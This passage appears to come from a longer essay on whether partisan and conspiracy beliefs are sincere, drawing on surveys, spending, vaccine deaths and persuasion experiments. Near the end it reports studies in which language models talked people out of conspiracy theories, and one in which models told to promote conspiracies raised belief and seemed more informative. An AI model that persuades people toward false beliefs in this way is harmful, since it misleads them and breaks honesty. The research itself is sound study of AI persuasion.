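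Careless answers can make it look as if people are doing dangerous things. In a 2020 survey for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 4% of respondents said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to protect themselves from Covid. Leib Litman and colleagues repeated the survey with checks for people who answered carelessly or said yes to everything. All the reports of swallowing household cleaners came from people who failed these checks, which left no evidence that anybody had drunk bleach to prevent Covid.

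Careless answers distort survey results most for rare beliefs. If 4% of respondents tick "yes" without reading, a claim that nobody believes will get 4% support, which would look like 10 million believers in a country of 250 million adults. If half of the other respondents believe a claim, the same careless people would raise its support only from 50% to 52%. They would also make odd beliefs seem to go together, because a person who ticks "yes" to the claim about raccoons also ticks "yes" to the one about lizardmen.

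Comparing groups helps to distinguish carelessness from group signalling, because people who don't read the question should make much the same mistakes whichever party they support. In the inauguration study, the 2% of Clinton voters who chose the smaller crowd roughly indicate how many people were careless or joking. That leaves about 13% of Trump voters who were probably taking Trump's side. Trolls, who give false answers to annoy researchers, are harder to identify. They read the questions, so they pass attention tests, and they may most enjoy giving false answers that also support their party.

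Carelessness is also a problem for the payment test. Someone who does not read the question will not respond to the reward either, so his answer will stay the same and he will look sincere. In July 2021, 7.6% of the Democrats in Graham and Yair's survey predicted that Trump would return to office within weeks, as did 8.3% of those who had a chance of winning money. It is unlikely that so many Democrats believed this. If Republicans were just as careless, about half of the 14.9% of them who made the same prediction may not have believed it either, even though money hardly affected their answers.

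Carelessness cannot explain why 55.0% of Republicans, but only 8.6% of Democrats, endorsed the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election. In another of Graham and Yair's surveys, Democrats who endorsed the claim tended to reject it when asked again, as people would if they had ticked the wrong box, while Republicans who endorsed it mostly did so again.

### What sincerity leaves open

If a Republican says that the election was stolen, says so again when a researcher asks him to be honest, and backs his view with money, he almost certainly believes it. But he might have come to believe it because every politician and broadcaster he trusts told him so, or because his friends made it unpleasant to express doubts.

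Paying him a dollar for the right answer would not show which of these histories is his. The payment changes what he gains from answering today, but his friends' approval may already have affected what he knows and whom he trusts. If it has, the answer he thinks is most accurate will be the one they would have wanted him to give.

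## Do people act on the beliefs they share with their group?

Someone who gives a wrong answer in a survey loses at most a dollar or two. He can lose far more by acting on a wrong belief about his job, savings or health, so his behaviour is a stronger test of what he believes. A belief looks factual if it guides people's choices when they have a lot to lose, and symbolic if they only state it.

Choices that involve sacrifice can also be signals of group membership. A man who spends every Saturday at rallies may want his friends to see him there, and signalling theories predict that loyal members will make such sacrifices. Private choices, such as what people buy on a credit card, are better evidence of what they believe because almost no one else sees them.

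### Pizzagate

In the autumn of 2016, WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Users of online forums decided that phrases such as "cheese pizza" were code for child abuse. They then claimed that senior Democrats were abusing children at Comet Ping Pong, a pizzeria in Washington, DC. The restaurant has no basement, though many versions of the claim said the children were in one.

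In a December 2016 survey by Public Policy Polling, 14% of Trump voters said they thought Clinton was connected to a child sex ring run from a Washington pizzeria, and another 32% were not sure. Nearly 63 million people had voted for Trump, so 14% of them would be almost 9 million. An Economist/YouGov poll that month asked about the emails instead, and 46% of Trump voters said the emails probably or definitely contained code words for paedophilia and satanic abuse.

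On 4 December, Edgar Maddison Welch drove about 350 miles from North Carolina to the restaurant with a rifle and a revolver. He searched the building and shot at the lock of a closed door, which led to a storage room. When he found no children, he surrendered to the police. He later told the *New York Times* that "the intel on this wasn't 100 percent", and a court sentenced him to four years in prison. Welch treated the claim much as Sally treated her belief about the marble, in that he went to look and stopped when he saw that he was wrong.

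Hardly anyone else did anything comparable. Staff received threats, and in March 2017 a few dozen people demonstrated near the White House to demand an investigation. Many others left the restaurant one-star reviews. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier discusses one that complained of undercooked pizza and of well-dressed men at the bar staring at children. Mercier thinks a bad review is a very odd response to child abuse, and that Welch was unusual in taking the claim at face value. He uses Sperber's distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs to explain the others. He thinks most believers held the claim reflectively, so they could assert and discuss it without treating it as ordinary information about a building in Washington.

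Sommer suggests that believers may have done nothing because the restaurant was far away and a rescue would have been dangerous. Levy accepts that distance and danger kept some people at home, but doubts that they explain why so few acted. He says that if the polls were right, several hundred thousand believers lived within easy driving distance of Washington. Thousands of them would have owned guns, and some would have been police officers.

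Levy's local figure may be too high, since the area around Washington votes heavily for Democrats and most believers were Republicans. But even if it is ten times too high, tens of thousands of believers lived nearby.

The number of believers makes it hard to attribute their inaction to each expecting somebody else to act, a common reason for doing nothing in an emergency. If only one in 10,000 of the 9 million had gone to the restaurant to free the children, about 900 people would have turned up. Believers also had little reason to think that somebody else was dealing with it, because according to the theory the authorities were protecting the abusers, who were powerful people.

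Levy thinks a central reason for the inaction is that many people who endorsed the claim did not believe it. He cites a 2018 study in which Jesse Lopez and Sunshine Hillygus flagged 55% of those who said they believed in Pizzagate as likely insincere. But this would leave much of the inaction unexplained. If 55% of the 9 million were insincere, about 4 million sincere believers would remain, and almost all of them stayed at home too.

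Many of those 4 million were probably unsure. A person who thinks there is a one in five chance that a rumour is true may tell a pollster that she believes it, but she would be reckless to storm a restaurant over it. She could still have called the police or joined the demonstration. But people also do little about terrible things they don't doubt. Most people accept that children die of malaria every day and that a donation could save some of them, yet most give nothing, even though giving is safe and quick. Pizzagate believers thought they knew the address and the culprits, which should have made them feel more urgency. Still, the malaria example shows that inaction does not prove that a belief is missing or of a special kind, even when lives are at stake.

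### Spending after elections

Supporters of the president's party rate the economy more highly than supporters of the other party do. If both groups believe what they say, we might expect people in Republican areas to spend more after a Republican wins the presidency, and people in Democratic areas to spend less.

Gerber and Huber tested this in 2009 using quarterly figures for taxable sales in American counties. They found that the change in a county's consumption after a presidential election was correlated with its party loyalties. Because they measured spending rather than survey answers, the result seemed to show that partisans really perceive the economy differently.

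McGrath (2017), in *Economic Behavior and the Partisan Perceptual Screen*, reanalysed their data and found that the result depended on Texas in the 1996 election. Without those data, the relationship between party and spending disappeared. McGrath also collected data on the next two presidential elections and found no effect in either.

Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2015), in *Government Economic Policy, Sentiments, and Consumption*, compared what people said with what they bought by matching the University of Michigan's consumer survey to county-level records of new car purchases and credit card spending. When the presidency changed parties after the 2000 and 2008 elections, people in counties that favoured the losing party lost confidence in the government's economic policy. The estimated difference between a county that voted entirely for the loser and one that voted entirely for the winner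 was 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large. No such shift followed the elections of 2004 and 2012, when the president was re-elected.

After Obama's victory in 2008, people in areas that had opposed him said they planned to buy fewer cars, but neither car purchases nor card spending changed detectably. The estimates rule out a large effect, though not a small one. A one-standard-deviation rise in confidence could still have raised the growth of card spending by up to 3.4 percentage points.

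The 2016 election had a much greater effect on what people said. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Sufi teaches, optimism among Trump's supporters, relative to his opponents, rose eight or nine times as much as it had among George W. Bush's supporters after the 2000 election. Republicans told Gallup that they were spending 6% more. Yet by June 2017, people in the counties that had voted heavily for Trump had not bought more cars. In the 2023 version of their study, *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*, Mian and colleagues again found large shifts in expectations. The Gallup answers are a reason for caution when using surveys to study behaviour, because people can exaggerate what they do as easily as what they believe.

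McGrath concludes that the evidence now favours the view that partisanship does not filter people's perceptions of the economy. On this view, partisans give different answers mainly to support their side. However, people can hold a sincere belief about the national economy and still have little reason to change their spending. Suppose a Democrat expects unemployment to rise from 4% to 5% under a Republican president. If her job is as exposed as anyone else's, her own chance of being out of work rises by one percentage point. Even if any spell of unemployment would last a whole year, her expected income falls by only about 1%, which gives her little reason to put off buying a fridge.

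*Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (Koh, Monninger and Wang, 2026) supports this explanation with surveys covering 12 presidential elections. Republicans put the chance of rising unemployment 7.4 percentage points lower after the 2016 election than before it, and 11.2 points lower after the 2024 election. Democrats put it 7.7 points lower after Biden's victory in 2020. But people's estimates of their own chance of losing their job barely changed, and their reported spending didn't diverge by party around 2016 or 2020.

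Koh and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate how much spending should change. The model predicted that spending would have swung much more than the surveys show if households had treated their forecast for the whole country as the risk to their own jobs. When the model used people's stated risk of losing their own job, the swings were modest and close to the real ones.

Most people in these surveys had not said which party they supported, so Koh and colleagues inferred it from characteristics such as age, education and region. Where they could check, they were right only 56.7% of the time. Such errors make any difference between the parties harder to detect. The swing in unemployment forecasts was big enough to show up anyway, but a modest difference in spending might not have been.

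Some studies find that partisans act on their views when they spend and invest. In *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption*, Kamdar and Ray (2023) argue from survey and spending data that party affiliation is central to both what households expect and how they consume. In 2022 Maarten Meeuwis and colleagues reported that investors who were probably Republicans moved their savings towards shares after Trump's 2016 victory, while probable Democrats moved towards safer assets. Investors' friends rarely see their portfolios, and a mistake could reduce their pensions, so these investors seem to have been acting on factual beliefs.

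Share ownership, however, suggests that Democrats don't act on their greater optimism when a Democrat is president. *Left Behind* (Ke, 2020) found that Democrats are less likely than Republicans to own shares, even when they have similar incomes, wealth and education. This gap widens under Democratic presidents, but it should narrow if Democrats acted on their optimism.

### The 2024 election

Democrats' and Republicans' views of the economy reversed again after Trump won the 2024 election. Between October and December 2024, the Michigan index of consumer sentiment fell from 91.4 to 70.9 among Democrats and rose from 53.6 to 81.6 among Republicans, according to Axios' *Democrats are gloomy about the economy, and Republicans are optimistic* (2024). Graham's payment experiment the following spring suggests that most Democrats and Republicans believed the answers they gave.

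Yet pessimists may have reason to spend more. Many Democrats expected Trump's tariffs to raise prices, so it made sense for them to buy a washing machine, for example, before that happened. Joanne Hsu, who directs the Michigan survey, told KVIA, a Texas television station, that people thought it was a better time to buy such goods because they expected prices to soar. Republicans did not think it was a good time. Koh and colleagues also found that Democrats were briefly keener than Republicans to buy durable goods, although their candidate had lost. By January, Hsu told Marketplace (2025), Republicans were spending because they felt confident, while Democrats were spending because they were afraid.

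If she is right, people with opposite beliefs were spending more for opposite reasons. A researcher who compared only the totals would find little difference between the parties and might wrongly conclude that neither was acting on its beliefs. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask people what they expect to happen to prices as well as to the economy in general.

NBC Philadelphia (2024) reported that shipping volumes surged in many Republican states after the election and fell in most Democratic ones. This would fit the simpler idea that happy voters spend more, but shipments also depend on businesses' orders and warehouse locations, so they are weak evidence of what individual voters bought.

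The 2024 election also raises a doubt about Koh and colleagues' explanation. In Morning Consult's *Partisanship Colors Consumers' Views of Personal Finances* (2025), people's views of their own finances also shifted along party lines after the vote. Republicans may have expected to gain personally from Trump's policies, or party loyalty may now affect what people say even about their own finances.

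### Vaccines and deaths

Covid gave people much stronger reasons to act on accurate beliefs than a change of president does. Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues (2020) used location data from about 15 million smartphones a day to measure how much Americans reduced their movements between March and May 2020. The reduction was 14% smaller in counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 than in counties that had voted for Clinton. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for factors such as local infections, income and population density.

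Democrats and Republicans also differed widely over vaccines. In September 2021, when any adult could get one free, the health research organisation KFF found that 90% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans said they had had at least one dose. Some people may have given the answer that suited their party, so data on deaths are especially useful because they don't depend on what people say in surveys.

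Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz (2023) linked 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter registration records from 2017. They estimated how many people of each party, age group and county would normally have died, and counted deaths above that number as excess. Before vaccines were available to all adults, Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates after the researchers adjusted for age and place. From May 2021, there were roughly 26 excess deaths among Republicans for every 100 expected, compared with 18 among Democrats. The Republican rate was 7.7 percentage points, or 43%, higher.

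The researchers did not know which of these people had been vaccinated, or most of the other ways they differed. Republicans and Democrats differ in education, work and general health, but lasting differences like these should have produced a gap in the first year of the pandemic as well. Comparing people of the same age in the same county also removes many differences in local hospitals and infection rates. The gap was larger in counties where fewer people were vaccinated, as we would expect if differences in vaccination caused it.

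Vaccination is the most likely explanation for a large part of the gap, but other explanations remain possible. Republicans may have gone back to crowded bars sooner than Democrats in the summer of 2021, when a more infectious variant was spreading. Most of the gap came from Ohio, and it is not clear why Florida differed.

These results suggest that beliefs associated with a group affect more than what people say. Some people apparently relied on such beliefs when a mistake could kill them, which is when Van Leeuwen would expect them to rely on factual belief rather than religious credence. Levy's explanation fits more easily, because someone who trusts sources that describe the vaccine as useless or dangerous would sincerely believe them and refuse it.

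Social reward may also have mattered, since friends ask each other whether they have had the vaccine. Refusing it also takes no effort, so a person with only slight doubts can stay unvaccinated by never making an appointment. Someone attempting a rescue at Comet Ping Pong had to drive there and risk prison. We should therefore expect even weak beliefs about vaccines to affect the behaviour of more people than stronger beliefs about a pizzeria.

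### The Sunday effect

Religious people sometimes act on their faith much more on the day they worship than during the rest of the week. Deepak Malhotra (2010) studied people who had been outbid in online charity auctions. Each received a message encouraging another bid. On days when they attended their place of worship, religious people were more likely than non-religious people to bid again if the message appealed to charity. Religion made no difference on other days, or on any day if the message appealed to the bidder's competitive spirit.

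The bids involved real money, and few people were watching. Benjamin Edelman found a similar pattern in a 2009 study of online pornography subscriptions, which people also hide from others. In places where more people attend religious services, a smaller share of subscriptions began on Sundays. But people there bought about as many subscriptions overall as people elsewhere, so they seem to have bought them on other days instead.

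Van Leeuwen's theory predicts such results, because it holds that a credence guides behaviour mainly in its own setting. Levy says Sommer can explain the Sunday effect too. A sermon may be a reminder, like the call to prayer in Marrakech. Reminders explain the auction results well. They explain Edelman's results less well if people buy pornography on Wednesday even though they remember that it is a sin, but his data cannot show what anyone remembered.

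### How weakly beliefs predict behaviour in general

Before concluding from people's inaction that they hold a special kind of belief, we need to know how often people act on their ordinary beliefs. They do so less often than most people would guess. In *Psychological Inquiry* in 2025, Javier Granados Samayoa and Dolores Albarracín proposed a theory of how beliefs lead to behaviour and replied to its critics. Their reply, *Beliefs and Belief-to-Behavior Inferences*, cites a review of earlier meta-analyses in which the average correlation with behaviour was 0.17 for beliefs and 0.45 for habits. Squaring these figures shows that beliefs accounted for about 3% of the differences in people's behaviour, and habits for about 20%.

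Among health workers, getting the flu vaccine in a given year correlated more strongly with having been vaccinated in the past (0.55) than with the false belief that the vaccine causes flu (−0.30). Someone can think the vaccine is safe and still not get it because she has never got into the habit.

Granados Samayoa and Albarracín argue that a belief affects behaviour when a person infers from it what she should do, a step they call a belief-to-behaviour inference. The belief that God exists does not by itself imply any particular action. A believer might infer that God wants her to help the poor, then that she should volunteer at a shelter, then that she should go this Saturday. If she misses one of these inferences, or makes them all but is too tired on Saturday, she will not act on her belief.

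In a test of this idea, 102 people each read four articles about invented products, two describing good qualities and two describing bad ones. For one article of each kind, participants listed what they would need to know to check whether it was true. For the other, they listed how it might affect their behaviour. When they had thought about behaviour, their attitudes to the product and their intention to support restrictions on it depended more on what they had read. The experiment did not measure what participants later did, so it supports only the step from belief to attitudes and intentions.

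The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre objected that the theory nearly amounts to the claim that beliefs lead to action when people are deciding how to act. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín replied that its predictions could turn out to be false, for example those about how tiredness or distraction will weaken the effect of a belief. Roland Imhoff and Aileen Oeberst questioned whether 0.17 is really low, since researchers often observe a behaviour only once, which is an unreliable measure. Unreliable measurement may lower the figure somewhat, but it does not explain why habits predict the same sort of behaviour much better.

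Sommer and Kerem Oktar thought the theory still tied belief too closely to behaviour. They pointed out that hunger, mood, mental effort and lack of control can all keep people from acting on a belief. If so, George may fail to act on his belief that Trump is secretly president for the same reasons that other people don't act on most of their beliefs.

Pizzagate is different because it takes very little reasoning to see that captive children need help. The method Granados Samayoa and Albarracín used on invented products could test whether believers had failed to take that step. Researchers could ask some believers to write down what they should do if the claim is true, then offer all of them an easy way to report it to the police. If believers had never thought about what to do, those who wrote an answer should be more likely to make a report than those who didn't. If they were professing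 the claim out of loyalty or enjoying it as a story, writing an answer should make little difference to reporting, though it might lead some to admit that they never believed the claim.

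## Do group beliefs change with evidence?

Edgar Maddison Welch gave up his belief about Comet Ping Pong after he searched the building. Most people can't check a group belief that way. The evidence reaches them as statistics, news reports and other people's arguments.

If people hold a belief out of loyalty to a group, evidence against it should have little effect. The evidence might even backfire and make them more convinced, because a challenge to the group gives them a reason to defend it. Skilled reasoners should be the hardest to persuade, since Kahan expects them to be best at finding flaws in evidence that threatens their group. But if people hold a belief because they trust the sources that told them, good evidence should shift their views, though perhaps not by much if those sources dispute it. Skill at reasoning should then make people more accurate, whichever side the evidence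 favours.

### Skin cream and gun control

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether skill with numbers protects people from political bias. In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. They also used word problems to measure each person's numeracy, which means both mathematical ability and a habit of thinking carefully about numbers.

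For some participants, the study was about a new cream for skin rashes.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the cream** | 223 | 75 |
| **Did not use the cream** | 107 | 21 |

At a glance the cream seems to work. Among the people who used it, far more got better than got worse, and more people got better with it than without it. But many more people used the cream than went without, so we have to compare proportions:

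- With the cream, 223 out of 298 people got better, or 75%.
- Without the cream, 107 out of 128 people got better, or 84%.

Some participants saw numbers showing that people who used the cream were more likely to get worse than people who didn't. Others saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the right answer was that the cream helped.

The remaining participants saw these numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows were cities with and without a ban, and the columns counted cities where crime had fallen or risen. Again there were two versions. In one, the right answer was that cities with a ban did better, and in the other, that they did worse.

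59% of all participants got the problem wrong. When it was about skin cream, 75% of the most numerate tenth got it right, and liberals and conservatives did about equally well. Only 57% of the most numerate tenth got it right when it was about guns. In that version, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer if it suited their political side than if it suited the other. Among less numerate people, the difference was 25 points.

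Kahan and colleagues think the numerate participants used their skill selectively. Suppose a numerate liberal glances at the table and the ban seems to have increased crime. She doesn't like this, so she works out the proportions and discovers that the ban did the opposite. If the ban seems at first to have reduced crime, she is satisfied and stops there. A less numerate liberal may be just as unhappy to see an apparent increase, but she is less likely to find the mistake.

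The evidence that numeracy made the bias worse was not very precise. The extra gap among the highly numerate was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16. Only about 110 people were in the most numerate tenth, and they were spread across four versions of the table. The experiment also tested how people read a table, not whether they would change their minds about gun control. Some may simply have ticked the answer that suited their side.

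### Attempts to repeat the result

The experiment found that people misread data that conflicted with their side's views, and that numerate people did so more than others. Later studies support the first finding much better than the second.

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave a similar problem about immigration to 746 western Europeans. Participants' outlooks again affected their answers, but the highly numerate were no more polarized than anyone else. In 2022 Lind and colleagues asked about 1,000 Swedes to interpret figures on refugees and crime. People who identified mainly with their nation were 18 percentage points more likely than people with a global outlook to read the figures correctly when they linked refugees to more crime, and 20 points less likely when they linked refugees to less crime. The more numerate participants were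 less biased.

Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, chose their analysis before collecting any data, so they could not pick whichever one gave the most interesting result. The philosophical paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists their study among several that did not find the motivated numeracy effect. It also cites Stagnaro and colleagues (2023), who took account of criticisms of earlier replications and still did not find the effect in a large random sample of Americans.

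Those complaints began early. When Ballarini and Sloman reported that they had failed to reproduce the effect while testing a way to reduce bias, Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned in a reply whether their study was a convincing replication. That was a fair question about one study, but a run of failures, including one designed to meet the objections, is harder to explain away.

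So skilled reasoners probably aren't much more biased about politics than other people, if at all. This counts against one of the more surprising predictions of the loyalty explanation, but the bias itself remains. People on both sides show it, and Guay and Johnston's 2022 study, which Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues later re-examined, found little evidence that conservatives are more prone to it than liberals.

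### When different starting points look like bias

Democrats and Republicans already disagree about many facts before an experiment begins. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that this makes the usual experiments hard to interpret. Researchers randomly assign people to see evidence that either suits or embarrasses their party. But the embarrassing evidence usually also conflicts with what people already believe, so they may be reacting to that conflict rather than to the embarrassment.

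Suppose Nina thinks there is an 80% chance that gun bans reduce crime, and Owen thinks there is a 20% chance. They hear about a new study and, before learning its result, both think it is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a worthless one 50% of the time. The study finds that bans reduce crime.

Nina would have expected a sound study to find this 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a worthless one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, she should now put the chance that the study is sound at 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%. Owen would have expected a sound study to find this only 26% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), so he should put the chance at 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%.

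Nina concludes that the study is probably sound, and Owen concludes that it is probably worthless. They had the same opinion of it beforehand, and neither cares what their friends think. Yet if a researcher asked them to rate the study's quality, their answers would look like partisan bias.

Owen should still learn something from the study. Since he gave it an even chance of being sound, he should have expected this result 70% of the time if bans work and 30% if they don't. The same is true of Nina, so both should multiply their odds by 7/3. Nina's confidence that bans reduce crime rises from 80% to 90%, and Owen's rises from 20% to 37%, even though he now thinks the study is probably worthless.

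Owen's beliefs about guns should not affect what he thinks the numbers in Kahan's table show, since that is just arithmetic, but they can affect whether he checks the numbers. If a woman's bathroom scales show that she has lost ten kilos overnight, she will step on them again. If they show the weight she expected, she won't, even though they could be wrong then too. A numerate participant who rechecks only surprising results will look like she is protecting her party.

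In three studies published in 2021, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate the two explanations by accounting for what each participant already believed about the issue. Political identity still affected how people reasoned, but no more among sophisticated thinkers than among others. Sophistication seemed instead to strengthen the effect of existing beliefs. This fits the explanation based on existing beliefs better than it fits Kahan's theory, though the remaining effect of identity suggests that existing beliefs don't explain everything.

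Kahan's group, the Cultural Cognition Project, had already proposed a way to distinguish the effect of group loyalty from that of prior beliefs. It argued that people have no real beliefs to start from on a new issue, so only a theory based on group loyalty predicts that they will divide along political lines. In 2009 Kahan and colleagues gave Americans balanced information about nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. People with different cultural outlooks drew opposite conclusions about its risks. This is useful evidence, but hardly anyone comes to a new technology with no relevant beliefs. Someone who thinks industry usually hides the dangers of its products has a reason to worry about nanotechnology before she knows what it is.

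As with Ruth and Carl, the calculation does not explain why Nina and Owen disagreed to begin with. Social pressure may have shaped their starting beliefs.

### The backfire effect

In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited students who supported or opposed the death penalty. Each student read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deterred murder and one suggesting that it didn't. Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better done. But the students also said they had become more convinced of their original views. Two equally good studies with opposite results should have left the students' views unchanged.

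However, the students were reporting how their own opinions had changed, which people are not very good at, and all of them read evidence on both sides. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with a better design. They randomly assigned people to read evidence for the death penalty, against it or both, and compared their opinions afterwards. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they had read. Experiments on gun control and the minimum wage did not produce a backlash either.

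The best-known evidence that corrections backfire comes from a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which some conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to say that it had. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants, and none reliably backfired. Nyhan and Reifler later worked with them on further studies. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist John Sides says that this work and Coppock's have "really tipped the scales" against backfire effects.

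That counts against the strongest version of the loyalty explanation, but a weaker version is still possible. In the same discussion, Andrew Little argues that it was a mistake to think that motivated reasoning leads to backlash. In his models, it often weakens the effect of evidence without reversing it. Suppose Owen's loyalty makes him give the study only half the weight he should, so that he multiplies his odds by the square root of 7/3. His confidence that bans reduce crime would then rise from 20% to 28% instead of 37%. He would have moved in the right direction despite his bias. To detect the bias, a researcher would have to know how far he should have moved.

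### Opposed groups move in the same direction

In a draft of his book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) argues that people of all political views change their minds in the same direction, and by about the same amount, in response to information. In one experiment, he and his co-authors had some participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul, who wanted to replace the tax code with a flat tax of 14.5%. The others read nothing. All participants then rated their support for a flat tax on a scale from 1 to 7.

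Among about 1,000 people recruited online, Republicans who had not read the article, a Republican senator's case for a flat tax, favoured the tax by over a point more than Democrats who had not read it. The gap was closer to two and a half points in a second group of journalists, lawyers, congressional staff and others who work around policy. In both groups, Democrats and Republicans who had read the article were more favourable than those who had not, by between half a point and a point. The difference among Democrats may be surprising, especially among those who work around policy, because the article's author was a Republican.

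Coppock finds that an article, an advertisement or a summary of research usually has a smaller effect, about five percentage points, and that about a third to a half of it remains ten days later. He also distinguishes being persuaded by a message from liking it. In his example, a progressive gets so angry with her uncle over Thanksgiving dinner that she likes him far less, but she ends up slightly more in favour of spending on border security. People who say they reject an argument may have moved towards it without noticing.

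Support for a flat tax depends partly on values, so it is not a purely factual belief. Coppock also deliberately leaves out most "group cues", which tell people what their own side or the other side thinks. Sides and Eunji Kim object that real political messages are full of them. Sides points to surveys in which Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on many issues over the years. Gay rights and legal cannabis are among the few issues on which they have moved together. The experiments and the surveys can both be right, because the two sides seldom see the same information outside an experiment.

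Baxter-King (2025) reports experiments that tested several kinds of message about Covid on Democrats and Republicans. When information had any effect, it moved both parties in the same direction by similar amounts. Endorsements from public figures polarized people, put them off or had no effect, depending on the endorser. The trust explanation can account for both results, since it makes sense to listen only to endorsers you trust. But people who wanted to side with their party would also have followed its leaders and ignored the other party's, so we can't tell from the effects of endorsements which explanation is right.

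### Arguing with conspiracy believers

One researcher's studies kept finding that people moved towards the evidence. *The Fairest Test*, his essay, describes an objection he imagined from the leading theorists of motivated reasoning, that tax policy is too dull to be a fair test of whether loyalty protects beliefs from evidence. His participants might not have held any beliefs worth defending.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked participants to choose and describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing, explain why, and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, which was given their reasons and told to talk them out of the belief. The conversation took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated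 topic.

In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The first study also followed people up after ten days and two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. Coppock, by contrast, found that the effects of ordinary messages faded. The drop in belief may have lasted because the model answered each person's own reasons for believing, which left them fewer reasons to return to the belief.

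The conversations also weakened belief in claims that divide the parties, including theories about fraud in the 2020 election, where belief fell by 10.6 points. The survey experiments suggested that most Republicans who say the election was stolen believe it, and some of them became less sure after hearing a detailed case against it. That is hard to explain if the belief only signals loyalty, since the same people would still approve of it.

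These figures come from the original paper, which contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes a warning that *Science* published in 2026. The researchers had excluded participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. Belief still fell by an average of about 20% of its starting level, and the fall still lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that Nyhan and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments, so the main finding looks secure.

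Several follow-ups tested how far the result extends. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 participants, and most of the changes made little difference. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 participants, found that the method worked even when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect does not depend on a special respect for machines. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a test run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, using conspiracy theories about the attack. According to *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026), researchers have shown that chatbots can counter such theories while they are still emerging.

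Beliefs may also weaken without counterevidence. Enders, Klofstad and colleagues built a chatbot that encouraged believers to reflect on what they were unsure of, and the believers became less convinced. Perhaps some of them had been less certain than they said.

People who are open to good arguments may also be open to bad ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory and told language models to argue either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants rated the models that promoted a theory as more informative. A later correction reversed the increase in belief. When the researchers told a model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies.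 So these people's beliefs responded to apparent evidence, as factual beliefs should, but this made them accurate only when the source was honest. Levy would expect this of people who rely on others for facts.

### Changed answers and unchanged loyalties

Believers became somewhat less confident in their theory on average, but most did not come to reject it. After the conversation in the first study, 27% of participants were below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they thought their theory was more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group. The rest were undecided or still thought it was more likely true.

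A shift of this size is compatible with strong social pressure. Suppose a woman who considered only the evidence would put the chance that the 2020 election was stolen at 10%, but years among friends who insist it was have raised her estimate to 85%. Evidence presented in a conversation then lowers it to 75%, which is still 65 points higher than it would be without her friends' influence. An experiment that gives her new information without changing her friends can measure the 10-point drop, but not the 65 points that her friends still account for.

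Belief fell less among people who considered the theory very important, as the loyalty explanation predicts. Costello and colleagues asked participants how important the theory was to their beliefs and understanding of the world. Among those who gave the highest rating, belief fell by only 5.8 points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 11. This question comes close to measuring identity centrality, so the result suggests that evidence has less effect on beliefs that are central to a person's identity. But people who care about a theory have probably also read more about it and have more reasons for believing it, which the model would have to answer. The same study found larger effects among people who trusted institutions and AI, which fits the trust explanation.

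The conversations were private, too. A man who tells a chatbot that he may have been wrong about the election loses nothing, because his friends will never know. In front of them, he might not admit it, or might take it back the next day. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, although they were less likely to still be doing so two months later.

People may accept a correction but keep the loyalty that went with the belief. During the 2016 campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed people fact-checks of Trump's claims about crime and unemployment. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him just as much as before. This could be because they supported Trump for other reasons and had simply trusted him on the figures, or because the figures had only been a way of supporting him and they could easily find another.

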